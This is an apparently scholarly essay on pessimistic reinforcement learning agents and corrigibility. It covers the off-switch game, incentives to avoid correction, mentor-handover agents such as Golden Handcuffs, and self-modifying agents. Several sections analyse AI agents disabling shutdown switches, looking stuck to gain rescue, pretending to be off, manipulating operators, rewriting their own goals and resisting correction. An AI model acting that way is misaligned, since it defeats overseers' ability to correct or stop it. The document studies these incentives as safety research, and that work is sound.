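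A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Two Types of Pessimism in Anxiety* (2026), tries to separate doubt about oneself from doubt about the environment. It extends the model with one parameter that distorts the choices the agent expects to make and another that distorts how it expects the environment to respond. Volunteers completed a two-stage decision task online and a questionnaire for each kind of doubt. The fitted parameters were associated with the questionnaire scores in the expected directions. But the evidence is preliminary, and the pattern disappeared in a fuller model that also estimated how quickly people learned, probably because changes in one parameter could offset changes in another.

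Engineers usually handle doubt about the world with a robust Markov decision process. They specify a set of possible environments, and the agent looks for the policy with the best value in the worst of them:

V(s) = max over policies π of ( min over environments p of V^π,p(s) )

V^π,p(s) is the value of following π from state s in environment p. Suppose the agent knows which button to press in the room but not how reliably the button works. If the button might work anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time, a robust agent values the room at 3. If data narrow the range to 70% to 90%, the value rises to 7. In both cases, the agent assumes that it will press the right button.

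The two kinds of doubt can be mathematically equivalent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied agents that expect an adversary to take over with probability α at each step and choose the worst action. This gives the same values as Gaskett's formula with β = α. They showed that the problem is a special case of a robust decision process, in which the set of possible environments contains every way the adversary might behave. The same probability can therefore represent the chance of a mistake, an attack or a machine fault.

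Tessler and colleagues also found that this pessimism can be useful. They trained simulated robots to cope with disturbed actions, and the robots performed better even when nothing disturbed them. The researchers suggest that the disturbances act as regularisation, which keeps the agent from relying too heavily on the exact conditions of its training.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, applied the same formula to systems such as power grids, where failures are rare but serious. Their agents can prepare for an attack without ever having experienced one. They also give an on-policy version, which replaces the maximum with the average over the agent's own policy:

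V(s) = (1 − κ) · (average of Q(s, a) under π) + κ · min Q(s, a)

The probability κ represents someone else taking control. The agent's own mistakes already lower its average reward, so a designer who used κ to represent them would count them twice. If the agent succeeds in the room 60% of the time, its average reward there is already 6. Adding a κ of 0.4 for the same mistakes lowers the estimate to 3.6, and the agent takes the easy door even though the room is really worth 6. The formula would also overstate how much most corrections reduce the agent's reward, since a supervisor who takes control isn't usually trying to minimise it.

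A third kind of pessimism is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records. Q-learning tends to overestimate actions with little data, and this agent can't try them itself to correct the estimates. Many offline methods therefore subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty from each action's estimated value, and choose the action with the highest resulting lower bound. Suppose pressing the right button has given a reward of 10 every time in the records, and the penalty is 8 divided by the square root of the number of presses. With one recorded press the lower bound is 2, so the agent prefers the easy door, but with two it rises to about 4.3 and the agent prefers the hard one.

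The three kinds of pessimism treat a task that is hard but learnable in different ways:

| What the agent doubts | How it values the task | What would raise the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own later choices | Low, even if it knows the right choice | A lower β |
| How the world will respond | High, unless the outcome of the right choice is uncertain | Data that rule out the worst environments |
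| Actions with little data | Low until the records contain enough successes | More recorded successes |

Under the last two remedies, an agent that can act needs data to raise its estimate, but the low estimate keeps it from collecting that data unless it can let a mentor choose, as some pessimistic agents do.

### How avoidance sustains itself

Avoidance keeps a low estimate low, but something else has to lower it first. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) makes this point about anxiety: if someone afraid of coffee shops never visits one, the fear won't fade, but staying away doesn't explain how it grew. The initial drop in the estimate could come from bad luck, early incompetence or pessimistic updates that spread a threat to distant states.

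Bad luck alone can keep a skilled agent away from the hard door for good. Suppose an agent succeeds in the room 90% of the time, always takes the door with the higher estimate, and moves its estimate for the hard door halfway towards each reward it gets there. Two failures in a row will always bring the estimate below 4, since even an estimate of 10 would fall to 5 and then 2.5. On average this happens within 110 visits. From then on, the agent takes the easy door every time, so it gets no more data about the room. If the agent instead overestimates the room, it keeps going in, and the rewards it gets there correct the estimate.

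Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They explored whether learning could produce the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to a person's character or an organisation's culture.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even when a learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without avoiding it completely. In one example, an option gives random payoffs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

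These learners average their data correctly, but bad starts have more lasting effects than good ones. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more samples bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, a single extra sample raises the expected average only to −2/3. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and disappears as the number of samples increases.

Denrell proved a similar result for learners who give more weight to recent payoffs, using an update of the same form as those in Sarsa and Q-learning. Conversely, he proved that a learner who samples an option more after a bad start will overestimate it on average. A training schedule that gave an agent extra practice at whatever it had done badly would therefore tend to raise its estimates.

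Accounting for sample size removes only part of the bias. Bayesian learners, who start with a correct prior and update it by the rules of probability, are right on average even if they sample less after a bad start. But when payoffs and prior are both normally distributed, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the prior's average, and a minority with high estimates balance them out.

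Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, found that even the best possible learning rule can leave some learners too pessimistic. In their model, a fox comes across a series of burrows. At each one it can dig, gaining 1 if it finds a rabbit and losing 1 if it finds a badger, or walk away for 0. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox initially considers the two environments equally likely, and has a 5% chance of dying at each step.

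After finding one badger, the fox is 75% sure that the environment is bad, and digging again would lose 0.25 on average. It should dig anyway, because a rabbit would be evidence that many more burrows are worth digging up. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, it is 90% sure that the environment is bad, and the information is no longer worth the risk. It stops digging, so its belief never changes again.

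After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the surviving foxes in a good environment wrongly believe that it is probably bad, while only 0.2% of those in a bad environment wrongly believe that it is good. The first figure is close to (1/3)², or 1/9, which is the chance that a fox in a good environment would ever get two badgers ahead. The pattern persists in a version of the model where the fox can listen for noises before it digs.

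A rule that made foxes more optimistic would help some of these foxes, but it would lower the average reward because foxes in bad environments would keep digging for longer. A fox can therefore be too pessimistic about its surroundings even when its reasoning is correct.

It is less clear whether anxious people explore less. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (2024) covers six studies of anxiety, of which three found more exploration and three found less. The studies differed in their tasks and in how they measured exploration.

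### When the agent could improve with practice

Digging doesn't change the fox's burrows, but a learning agent may get better at a task by attempting it. If so, an agent that avoids the task misses the chance to build skill as well as the information it would have gained.

Suppose the agent at the two doors succeeds 30% of the time and each visit to the room adds 5 percentage points. This is faster progress than in the earlier example, where each visit added one point. The first two visits cost the agent 1 and 0.5 points compared with the easy door. The third costs nothing, and the next two make up the loss:

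| Visit | Success rate | Average reward | Total compared with the easy door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 35% | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 4 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 45% | 4.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 | 0 |

Practice therefore loses the agent 1.5 points in total before it starts to gain. If the success rate levels off at 90%, an agent that practices would collect an average of 861 points over 100 visits, compared with 400 from the easy door. But an on-policy agent that always takes the door with the higher estimate never starts practicing, because its estimate is 3 for the hard door and 4 for the easy one. It avoids the early loss of 1.5 points but ends up with 461 fewer overall, even though its estimate of 3 was accurate.

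Including the agent's skill in the state doesn't solve this by itself. The value of a first visit would then include the effect of being more skilled afterwards, but on-policy values assume that the agent keeps its present policy of taking the easy door. Under that policy it would never use the extra skill, so the visit would still be valued as a loss of 1. A planner with a model of how practice affects its success rate could compare whole series of visits and find that six or more are worthwhile.

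### Exploration, other agents' data and optimism

Random exploration eventually gets the agent into the room. With ε at 0.1, an agent that prefers the easy door still takes the hard one on 5% of runs. If its estimate starts at 3 and its learning rate is 0.1, the estimate takes an average of eight visits, or about 160 runs, to rise above 4. The estimate lags behind the agent's skill, which by then has already reached a 70% success rate.

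Exploration works much less well if the agent must make several choices against its preference to reach the task. If it needs three in a row and makes each one 5% of the time, it reaches the task once in 8,000 runs on average. Reaching the task still doesn't help if the agent never succeeds and learns nothing from failing, a problem that also arises when language models train on tasks they always fail. García and Fernández add that random exploration wastes time in irrelevant parts of the environment and can damage the agent or its surroundings.

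An agent can have pessimistic values and still explore well. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) presents an algorithm for agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by the worst one. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy for such an agent, grows about as slowly as any algorithm can guarantee. An agent that wrongly gave up on a good option couldn't achieve this, because it would lose more reward with every run. But the algorithm seeks the best policy for the assumed failure rate. If that rate is too high, the agent can still settle on the easier task after exploring thoroughly.

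Data from another agent can replace some exploration. A Q-learning agent that learns from records of someone else pressing the right button will raise its estimate for the hard door towards 10, even if it has never been inside. Foxes that shared their findings would escape the trap too, since those still digging could correct the others. Sarsa benefits less directly, because its updates on these records would estimate the value of the other agent's behaviour.

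However, an agent can't always learn the skill from records. If a faulty motor makes the agent miss the right button, and the data record the button it actually hits, Q-learning will overvalue the hard door no matter how much of this data it gets. The agent will then expect too much of itself.

Designers can also make the agent start with an optimistic estimate. If its first estimate for the hard door is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, it tries that door immediately. Its early failures lower the estimate, but its success rate rises as it practises, and on average the estimate never falls below about 7. The agent therefore keeps practising until it is good at the task.

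If the agent can't improve, as in the room with the sign it can't read, the same optimism leads it to enter about 19 times and lose about 19 points in total. Optimism is reasonable when failures do little harm and many tasks are learnable. When a single failure can destroy the agent, designers can make it optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about safety. Theoretical work on constrained problems shows that an agent that already knows one safe policy can explore this way with a very low risk of ever breaking the safety limit.

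None of these remedies corrects a β that is too high. An agent with a β of 0.7 still ends up valuing the room at 3 if it starts with optimistic estimates, explores often and has perfect records of the right choice, because the updates keep pulling the estimate back down. Klima and colleagues proved that their methods converge to the ordinary optimal values if the assumed probability of failure shrinks to zero, so designers could lower β on a fixed schedule. Letting the agent lower β as it records successes in the room wouldn't help an agent that takes the easy door, because it would have no successes there to record.

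## When does expected failure make an agent seek help, and when does it make it avoid correction?

An agent that expects to fail behind the hard door can try anyway, stay away, or, if a supervisor is ready to step in, let the supervisor choose the button. Whether it welcomes the correction depends on how the return it expects without it compares with the return it expects with it.

### What the agent stands to lose

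Let C(s) be the return an agent expects from state s if a supervisor steps in there. Then:

gain from avoiding correction = V^π(s) − C(s)

An agent that maximises reward has a motive to avoid correction only if this gain is positive, and it will act on the motive only if the gain exceeds the reward it loses by avoiding correction. An agent that expects to perform poorly has a lower V^π(s), so its motive is weaker.

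Suppose one agent presses the right button on 30% of visits and another on 80%, so the room is worth 3 to the first and 8 to the second. The supervisor might end the run, which pays 0, or finish the task and earn the agent a reward of 6:

| Return after the supervisor steps in | Agent that succeeds 30% of the time | Agent that succeeds 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gains 3 by avoiding correction | Gains 8 by avoiding correction |
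| 6 | Loses 3 by avoiding correction | Gains 2 by avoiding correction |

If the supervisor ends the run, both agents prefer to avoid the intervention, though the weaker one has less reason to resist because it expects less from continuing. If an agent lost 5 points for disabling the supervisor's switch, only the stronger agent would disable it. If the supervisor finishes the task instead, the weaker agent prefers to accept the help, while the stronger one still prefers to avoid it.

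The second row depends on how the designers assign reward. A supervisor may finish the task perfectly, but if the agent gets no reward for it, C(s) is still 0.

The agent's estimates may also be wrong. A planner that assumes it will press the right button values the room at 10, so it turns down help worth 6 even if it succeeds only 30% of the time. An agent that is too pessimistic about itself makes the opposite mistake. If it succeeds 80% of the time but values the room at 3, it accepts the help and loses 2 points per visit on average.

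When the supervisor steps in also matters, because the comparison applies only to those occasions. If the supervisor stops an agent only when it is about to press a wrong button, neither agent loses any reward, since a wrong press yields 0 anyway. If the supervisor instead blocks only winning presses, because they start an unsafe machine, the agent loses a reward of 10 each time.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) generalizes this condition. An agent has a reason to resist human oversight if it expects interventions to leave it worse off and thinks they neither give it information about its goal nor catch its errors. But an agent that is completely certain of its goal can still welcome oversight because it expects the overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make.

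### Agents that rely on rescue

Rewarding an agent for being rescued can make it seek interruptions. If rescue is worth 6 and the easy door is worth 4, the weaker agent chooses the hard door and hands over control every time. It collects 600 over 100 visits but gets no practice. If it had attempted the hard door itself, and each attempt had added 5 percentage points to its success rate, as in the earlier example, its total would have averaged 861.

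The agent may also cause the interruption. If the supervisor helps only when the agent looks stuck, an agent that succeeds half of the time expects 5 from an honest attempt and 6 from looking stuck, so it has a reason to look stuck. Clark quotes a theorem by Thornley that covers both faults: under certain conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

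*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an extreme example. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot serves a person whose wishes it has to infer.) Designers worry that their robot's reward function might be faulty, so they give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The robot then shuts down whether or not the function is faulty, and never does anything useful.

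### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to accept correction, even without a reward for doing so, if it thinks the person correcting it knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot has one possible action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game in which nature first draws U at random.

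The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, and it has three choices. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch and gives a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Write p(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

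Δ = E( p(U) · U ) − max( E(U), 0 )

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, and is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human switches the robot off, the action would have been bad, so the robot is better off not taking it.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −5. One robot thinks it has a 30% chance of being good, and another thinks the chance is 80%:

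| | Robot that is 30% sure | Robot that is 80% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | −0.5 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 3 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Wait for a human who tosses a coin | −0.25 | 3.5 |

Both robots should wait for a human who never errs, but the less confident robot gains 3 by waiting and the more confident one gains only 1. The more confident robot should wait only if the human errs less than about 11% of the time, so at an error rate of 20% it does better by acting at once. The less confident robot should wait at error rates up to about 46%. Neither should wait for a human who decides by tossing a coin, because being switched off would then give the robot no information about the action.

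A robot that doubts its action too much also stops deferring to the human. If it gives the action a 5% chance of being good and the human errs 20% of the time, it expects a value of −0.55 from waiting for the human's decision, so it does better to switch itself off without asking.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula that shows what drives these results:

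Δ = σ² · E( p′(U) ) − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here p′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's worth, and a correction means that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human reliably tells better actions from worse ones. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Their example where the second term should outweigh the first is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would press the button for no good reason.

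The robots in this game are uncertain about what the human wants, whereas the agents in the hard room are uncertain about their own skill. The same calculation applies to uncertainty about skill if the human can see which button the robot is about to press and knows whether that press will win. But if a motor might slip at the last moment and the human can't foresee it, waiting for approval is no better than the better of the other two choices.

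Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers can strengthen its incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than that, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

An agent also seeks help only if asking reduces its payoff by less than the help adds. According to Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results require human feedback to carry no such penalty. The 80% robot gains only 1 from asking a perfect human, so it would act alone if asking reduced its payoff by more than 1.

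### When the human doesn't know everything

Garber and colleagues change the game so that the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code pays 0. Running it pays:

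| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code it has. On version 1.0, running the code would lose 1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it would gain 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The pair does better, with an average payoff of 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The whole improvement comes from version 1.0, where the person would have refused legacy code that was worth 3. The assistant avoids correction there because running the code is better than what would follow the correction, and the person benefits too because they share a payoff.

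Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without reducing the payoff when its information adds nothing to what the person already knows, even if the person doesn't know everything. The assistant never needs to defer when the person's information adds nothing to its own.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask. If the person sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Because the assistant then asks only about the other type, the person can infer from being asked which type it is, and can refuse it on the one version where it would crash the computer.

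An assistant can also become less deferential when it is allowed to send a few more messages before it acts, or when it is given less information. None of these examples involves an AI with bad goals or a person who makes mistakes. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of whether it is acting in someone's interest.

### When the agent is certain

In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to defer to a human is its uncertainty about what its action is worth. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by deferring to a human who never makes mistakes, and it loses value by deferring to one who sometimes does. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, because a robot that has learned everything it can about what people want has no further reason to let them correct it.

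In the game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

This might be harmless if the robot had learned people's wishes correctly, but Carey studies what happens when it hasn't and doesn't know it. In one game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50. The risky action's value depends on a hidden fact about the human's wishes, which is equally likely to be true or false. But 10% of robots have a sign error in their reward function, so they value the risky action at 54 when it is actually worth −50.

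A faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's wishes, but the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of games the human loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the payoff is never more than 2, the human's average payoff is negative whatever instructions they give.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the human can get 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if a faulty robot can avoid the states where the shutdown command works. Carey concludes that designers should look for methods that work as long as one small, verified part of the system is correct, even if some of the robot's beliefs are wrong.

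### An outside view of oneself

An agent could also base its doubt on its own record. One proposal for making agents corrigible is to have them take an "outside view" and estimate how often their reasoning has been right in similar situations.

Suppose an AI assistant is 99% sure that its boss wants it to wipe a computer. Before acting, it simulates itself working for many imaginary bosses, whose wishes it knows because it made them up. It finds that when it is this sure about wiping a computer, it is right only 30% of the time. With the payoffs from the off-switch table and a boss who errs 20% of the time, the assistant would ask first if it used the 30% figure, but would act at once if it trusted its original 99% estimate.

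The same test might stop an agent from disabling its off switch. If its simulated copies are usually wrong when they decide to disable theirs, the agent has evidence against its own conclusion, however convincing the reasoning seems.

The main objection is that the agent makes up the imaginary bosses using its own model of people. If the agent wrongly assumes that people care only about the final state of the world, not how it comes about, every imaginary boss will fit that assumption. The agent will then score well on its own test while misunderstanding every real boss. Carey's faulty robots would pass in the same way, because their simulated humans would have the same sign error.

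Real outcomes are better evidence, but the agent has to decide which past situations count as similar to this one. It also has to treat a correction as possible evidence against its model. An agent that is sure of its model might instead conclude that the person correcting it made a mistake.

The agent can take the outside view much more easily in the hard room. The reward shows whether each press was right, so the agent can estimate its success rate without a theory of what anyone wants. An agent can learn from experience that it is clumsy more easily than it can learn that it has misunderstood its task.

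### An agent that compares itself with a mentor

In the off-switch game, the agent defers only if it calculates that deferring is better. Other designs add a rule that hands control to a trusted mentor when the agent's expectations fall too low. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. The agent's values are discounted averages of rewards between 0 and 1.

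The agent selects models of the world in order of probability, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst result across these models is highest. If one plan would earn 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in three models and another would earn 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the agent picks the second, because its worst result is 0.4 rather than 0.1.

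To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It hands over if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if its own value is 0.4, the mentor's is 0.7, and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it hands over 15% of the time. It also hands over whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

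Handing over to a mentor lets a pessimistic agent learn about tasks it would never try by itself, because the mentor sometimes attempts them and the agent sees what happens. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of handing over shrinks to zero. The agent can also do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to take the 1 more than half the time.

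They also proved that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers can't specify the event in advance. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Experience before the event can't rule this model out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has to take it into account.

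### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve similar results with a simpler agent, which can have several mentors. It doesn't look for the worst case. It maximises expected reward, but its beliefs include the possibility of a very large loss. It works as follows:

1. The agent begins with a huge range of possible environments, roughly all those that a computer could simulate, and considers simpler ones more likely. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number.
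2. At each step, it calculates the highest value any plan could achieve according to its beliefs. As before, this value is a discounted average of future rewards.
3. If the value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
4. There is also a small chance that a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it. These stretches become rarer but longer over time.
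5. Otherwise, the agent carries out the first action of its best plan.

After long experience of good rewards in familiar situations, the agent considers a loss of L very unlikely there, but it can't rule one out in a new situation. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, the value is at most 1 − q(L + 1). A 2% chance is therefore enough to trigger a handover when L is 99, and 0.2% is enough when L is 999.

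The average number of safety handovers over the agent's whole life is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the true environment. If L is 99, γ is 0.9 and w is one in a thousand, that limit is about 6,800. The random handovers go on forever but take up a shrinking share of the time. With γ at 0.9, they would still give mentors control of about 19% of steps after a million steps, and about 3% after a billion.

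The performance result is a regret bound. The number of steps, out of the first T, on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3), so the fraction of such steps approaches zero as T grows. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate for their agent.

But the constants in the bound are so large that, with L at 99, it guarantees nothing for about the first 200 trillion steps. The bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed T anyway because no single shortfall exceeds 1. Over those steps, one term in the limit, 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3), is already greater than T. The agent might do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

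The safety result requires L to be large. If the shortest computer program that recognises an event is K bits long, and L is at least 2^(K + c) for a fixed constant c, the agent's own plans will never cause that event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the program doubles the required L. If c were 0, an event with a 100-bit program would need an L of about 10³⁰, which would make the regret bound useless for any realistic length of time.

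Like Cohen and Hutter's result, this guarantee depends on how good the mentors are. Once a mentor has caused a disaster, the guarantee that the agent won't cause it first no longer applies, although with a larger L the agent needs more precedents before it will do the same. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so the rule that prevents disasters may also prevent achievements that are beyond all of its mentors. Nobody can run the agent as described, because its calculations are not computable.

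### Plans that leave out the handover

Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent plans "as if it would never yield to a mentor". The value that triggers a handover is that of the agent's best plan, assuming it will carry out every step itself. The estimate therefore leaves out future interventions by mentors and the agent's own poor choices. The agent's doubt about how the world will respond is what lowers the estimate.

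This omission matters because an agent that foresaw handovers and allowed for them in its plans could have a motive to prevent them, but not to seek them. The agent estimates that its best plan is at least as good as any other policy, including the mentor's. If it values that plan at −1.2, it can't expect more than −1.2 from the mentor, and it may expect much less. By the comparison between V^π(s) and C(s), it therefore never expects to gain from a handover.

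In the off-switch game, the human knows something the robot doesn't, so the robot can expect to gain by waiting. The Golden Handcuffs agent models a mentor as a policy that responds to the same history the agent has seen, so it doesn't credit the mentor with any extra knowledge. It hands over control to the mentor because a rule requires it, even though its own calculation gives it no reason to do so.

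Cohen and Hutter's agent can rate the mentor above itself only because it judges its own plans by the worst case and the mentor by a randomly chosen case. Its plans also leave out any later handovers to the mentor.

An agent that leaves handovers out of its value estimates won't prepare for them, like the robot that starts up a ramp just before a scheduled shutdown. It may hand a mentor an unfinished task that only the agent knows how to complete. It may also avoid a situation that a mentor could handle but it couldn't handle alone.

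Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing but still takes its operators into account. If it learns that they expect the button to work and would scrap an agent that kept running, it may pretend to be off when they press it. Because it would get less reward while pretending, it may also try to persuade the operators or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be less vulnerable to this, because its own low estimate triggers the handover to a mentor, who can then redirect it or shut it down.

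They do not solve the problem that the agent might build a successor with no rule for handing control to a mentor. A mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

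## What changes when an agent predicts its own future behaviour?

Most of the agents discussed so far judge themselves by averages of past rewards, or plan without accounting for changes in their own behaviour. An agent could instead build a model of itself to predict what it will do later. If the model covers changes to the agent's program, the agent can predict how a correction would alter its behaviour before anyone has ever corrected it.

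### Three ways to value a new goal

An agent that can rewrite its own program makes two choices at every step: what to do now, and which policy or goal to have from the next step on. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied such agents mathematically. They represent a goal as a utility function, which gives every step a score between 0 and 1 and takes the place of the reward. To value a possible future, the agent needs to know which goal should score it and which policy it will be following by then. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of value function:

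- The hedonistic value function scores each future step by the goal the agent will have at that point.
- The ignorant value function scores the future by the current goal, and assumes that the agent will keep to its current policy whatever changes it makes to itself.
- The realistic value function also uses the current goal, but it predicts the agent's later actions from the policy it will have after the change.

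Write u for the score under the current goal and u′ for the score under the next one. Write π for the current policy and π′ for the one the agent will have after the change. In simplified notation:

Hedonistic: Q(s, a) = E( u′ + γ · V^π(s′) )

Ignorant: Q(s, a) = E( u + γ · V^π(s′) )

Realistic: Q(s, a) = E( u + γ · V^π′(s′) )

Suppose a robot's goal gives it a point for each blue block it sorts, up to 10 a day, and it sorts 8 a day. Its designers realise that they wanted red blocks. With a corrected goal, the robot would sort 9 red blocks a day and 1 blue one. The robot could also give itself a goal that awards 10 points every day whatever happens, and then do nothing. Over ten days without discounting, the options have these values:

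| Goal from tomorrow | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue blocks, as now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Red blocks, as the designers want | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 points whatever happens | 100 | 80 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot chooses a goal that gives it a perfect score whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than always switching to such a goal. They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new goal for itself. The new goal gives it full marks whether or not it wins. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to collect its score, and it could be hard to stop.

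The ignorant robot has no preference among the three options. Everitt and colleagues prove that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in how the agent modifies itself. The robot would let the designers correct it, but it might just as easily damage itself, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer. This is the same trade-off as with the off switch and the whisky.

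Only the realistic robot is sure to keep sorting blue blocks. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original goal and the actions the agent actually takes. The realistic value function calculates exactly that, so they call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". Their main theorem further shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original goal.

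The proof works because choosing the next policy is part of the current action. If a new policy would do worse in some situation the agent might reach, adopting it lowers the value of the current action, so an agent that takes the highest-valued action won't adopt it. The same choice arises under the new policy at the next step, so the argument repeats. The agent may still adopt policies that would do badly in situations it will never reach. It can also accept harmless changes, such as a faster way of computing the same actions, because the theorem doesn't require a penalty for self-modification.

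### Why the realistic agent resists correction

Like an actualist, the realistic robot considers what it would actually do after the correction. It expects to fail at sorting blue blocks, managing 1 a day instead of 8. In the previous section's terms, V^π(s) is 80 and C(s) is 10, so the robot gains 70 by avoiding the correction.

The agent would welcome a different kind of correction, such as an offer from the designers to retrain it to sort 9 blue blocks a day, because accepting would be worth 90. Poor skills also reduce its resistance to the change to red, as with the agents in the hard room. If it could sort only 2 blue blocks a day, it would gain only 10 by avoiding that change.

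Everitt and colleagues model only the changes an agent makes to itself, so their theorem doesn't cover changes made by other people. They mention resistance to designers as a problem that follows from the agent's aims. They add that a realistic agent may remove its own exploration, because random actions usually lower its expected score. In the two-door example, an agent that did this while its estimate for the hard door was too low might never discover the error.

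They also assume that the agent already knows how each change would affect its behaviour, whereas a real agent would have to learn to predict this.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, considers every computable environment and searches through all possible futures, assuming that it will make the best choice each time. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this search with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a list of candidate policies that might describe its own behaviour and gives each a weight. If h is the history so far and ω(π|h) is the weight of policy π, the forecast is:

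ζ(a|h) = the sum of ω(π|h) · π(a|h) over all candidate policies π

After every action, each policy's weight rises if it gave that action a higher probability than the overall forecast did, and falls if it gave a lower one. The agent has a similar weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ. It then chooses:

Self-AIXI's action = the action a with the highest Q^ζ(h, a), calculated in the mixture ξ

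The agent optimises only its next action and expects its later actions to follow its forecast of its own behaviour. It therefore uses an estimate of its on-policy value, where AIXI uses the optimal value. Because the agent always picks the best next action and learns from having done so, its forecast should gradually come to include these improvements.

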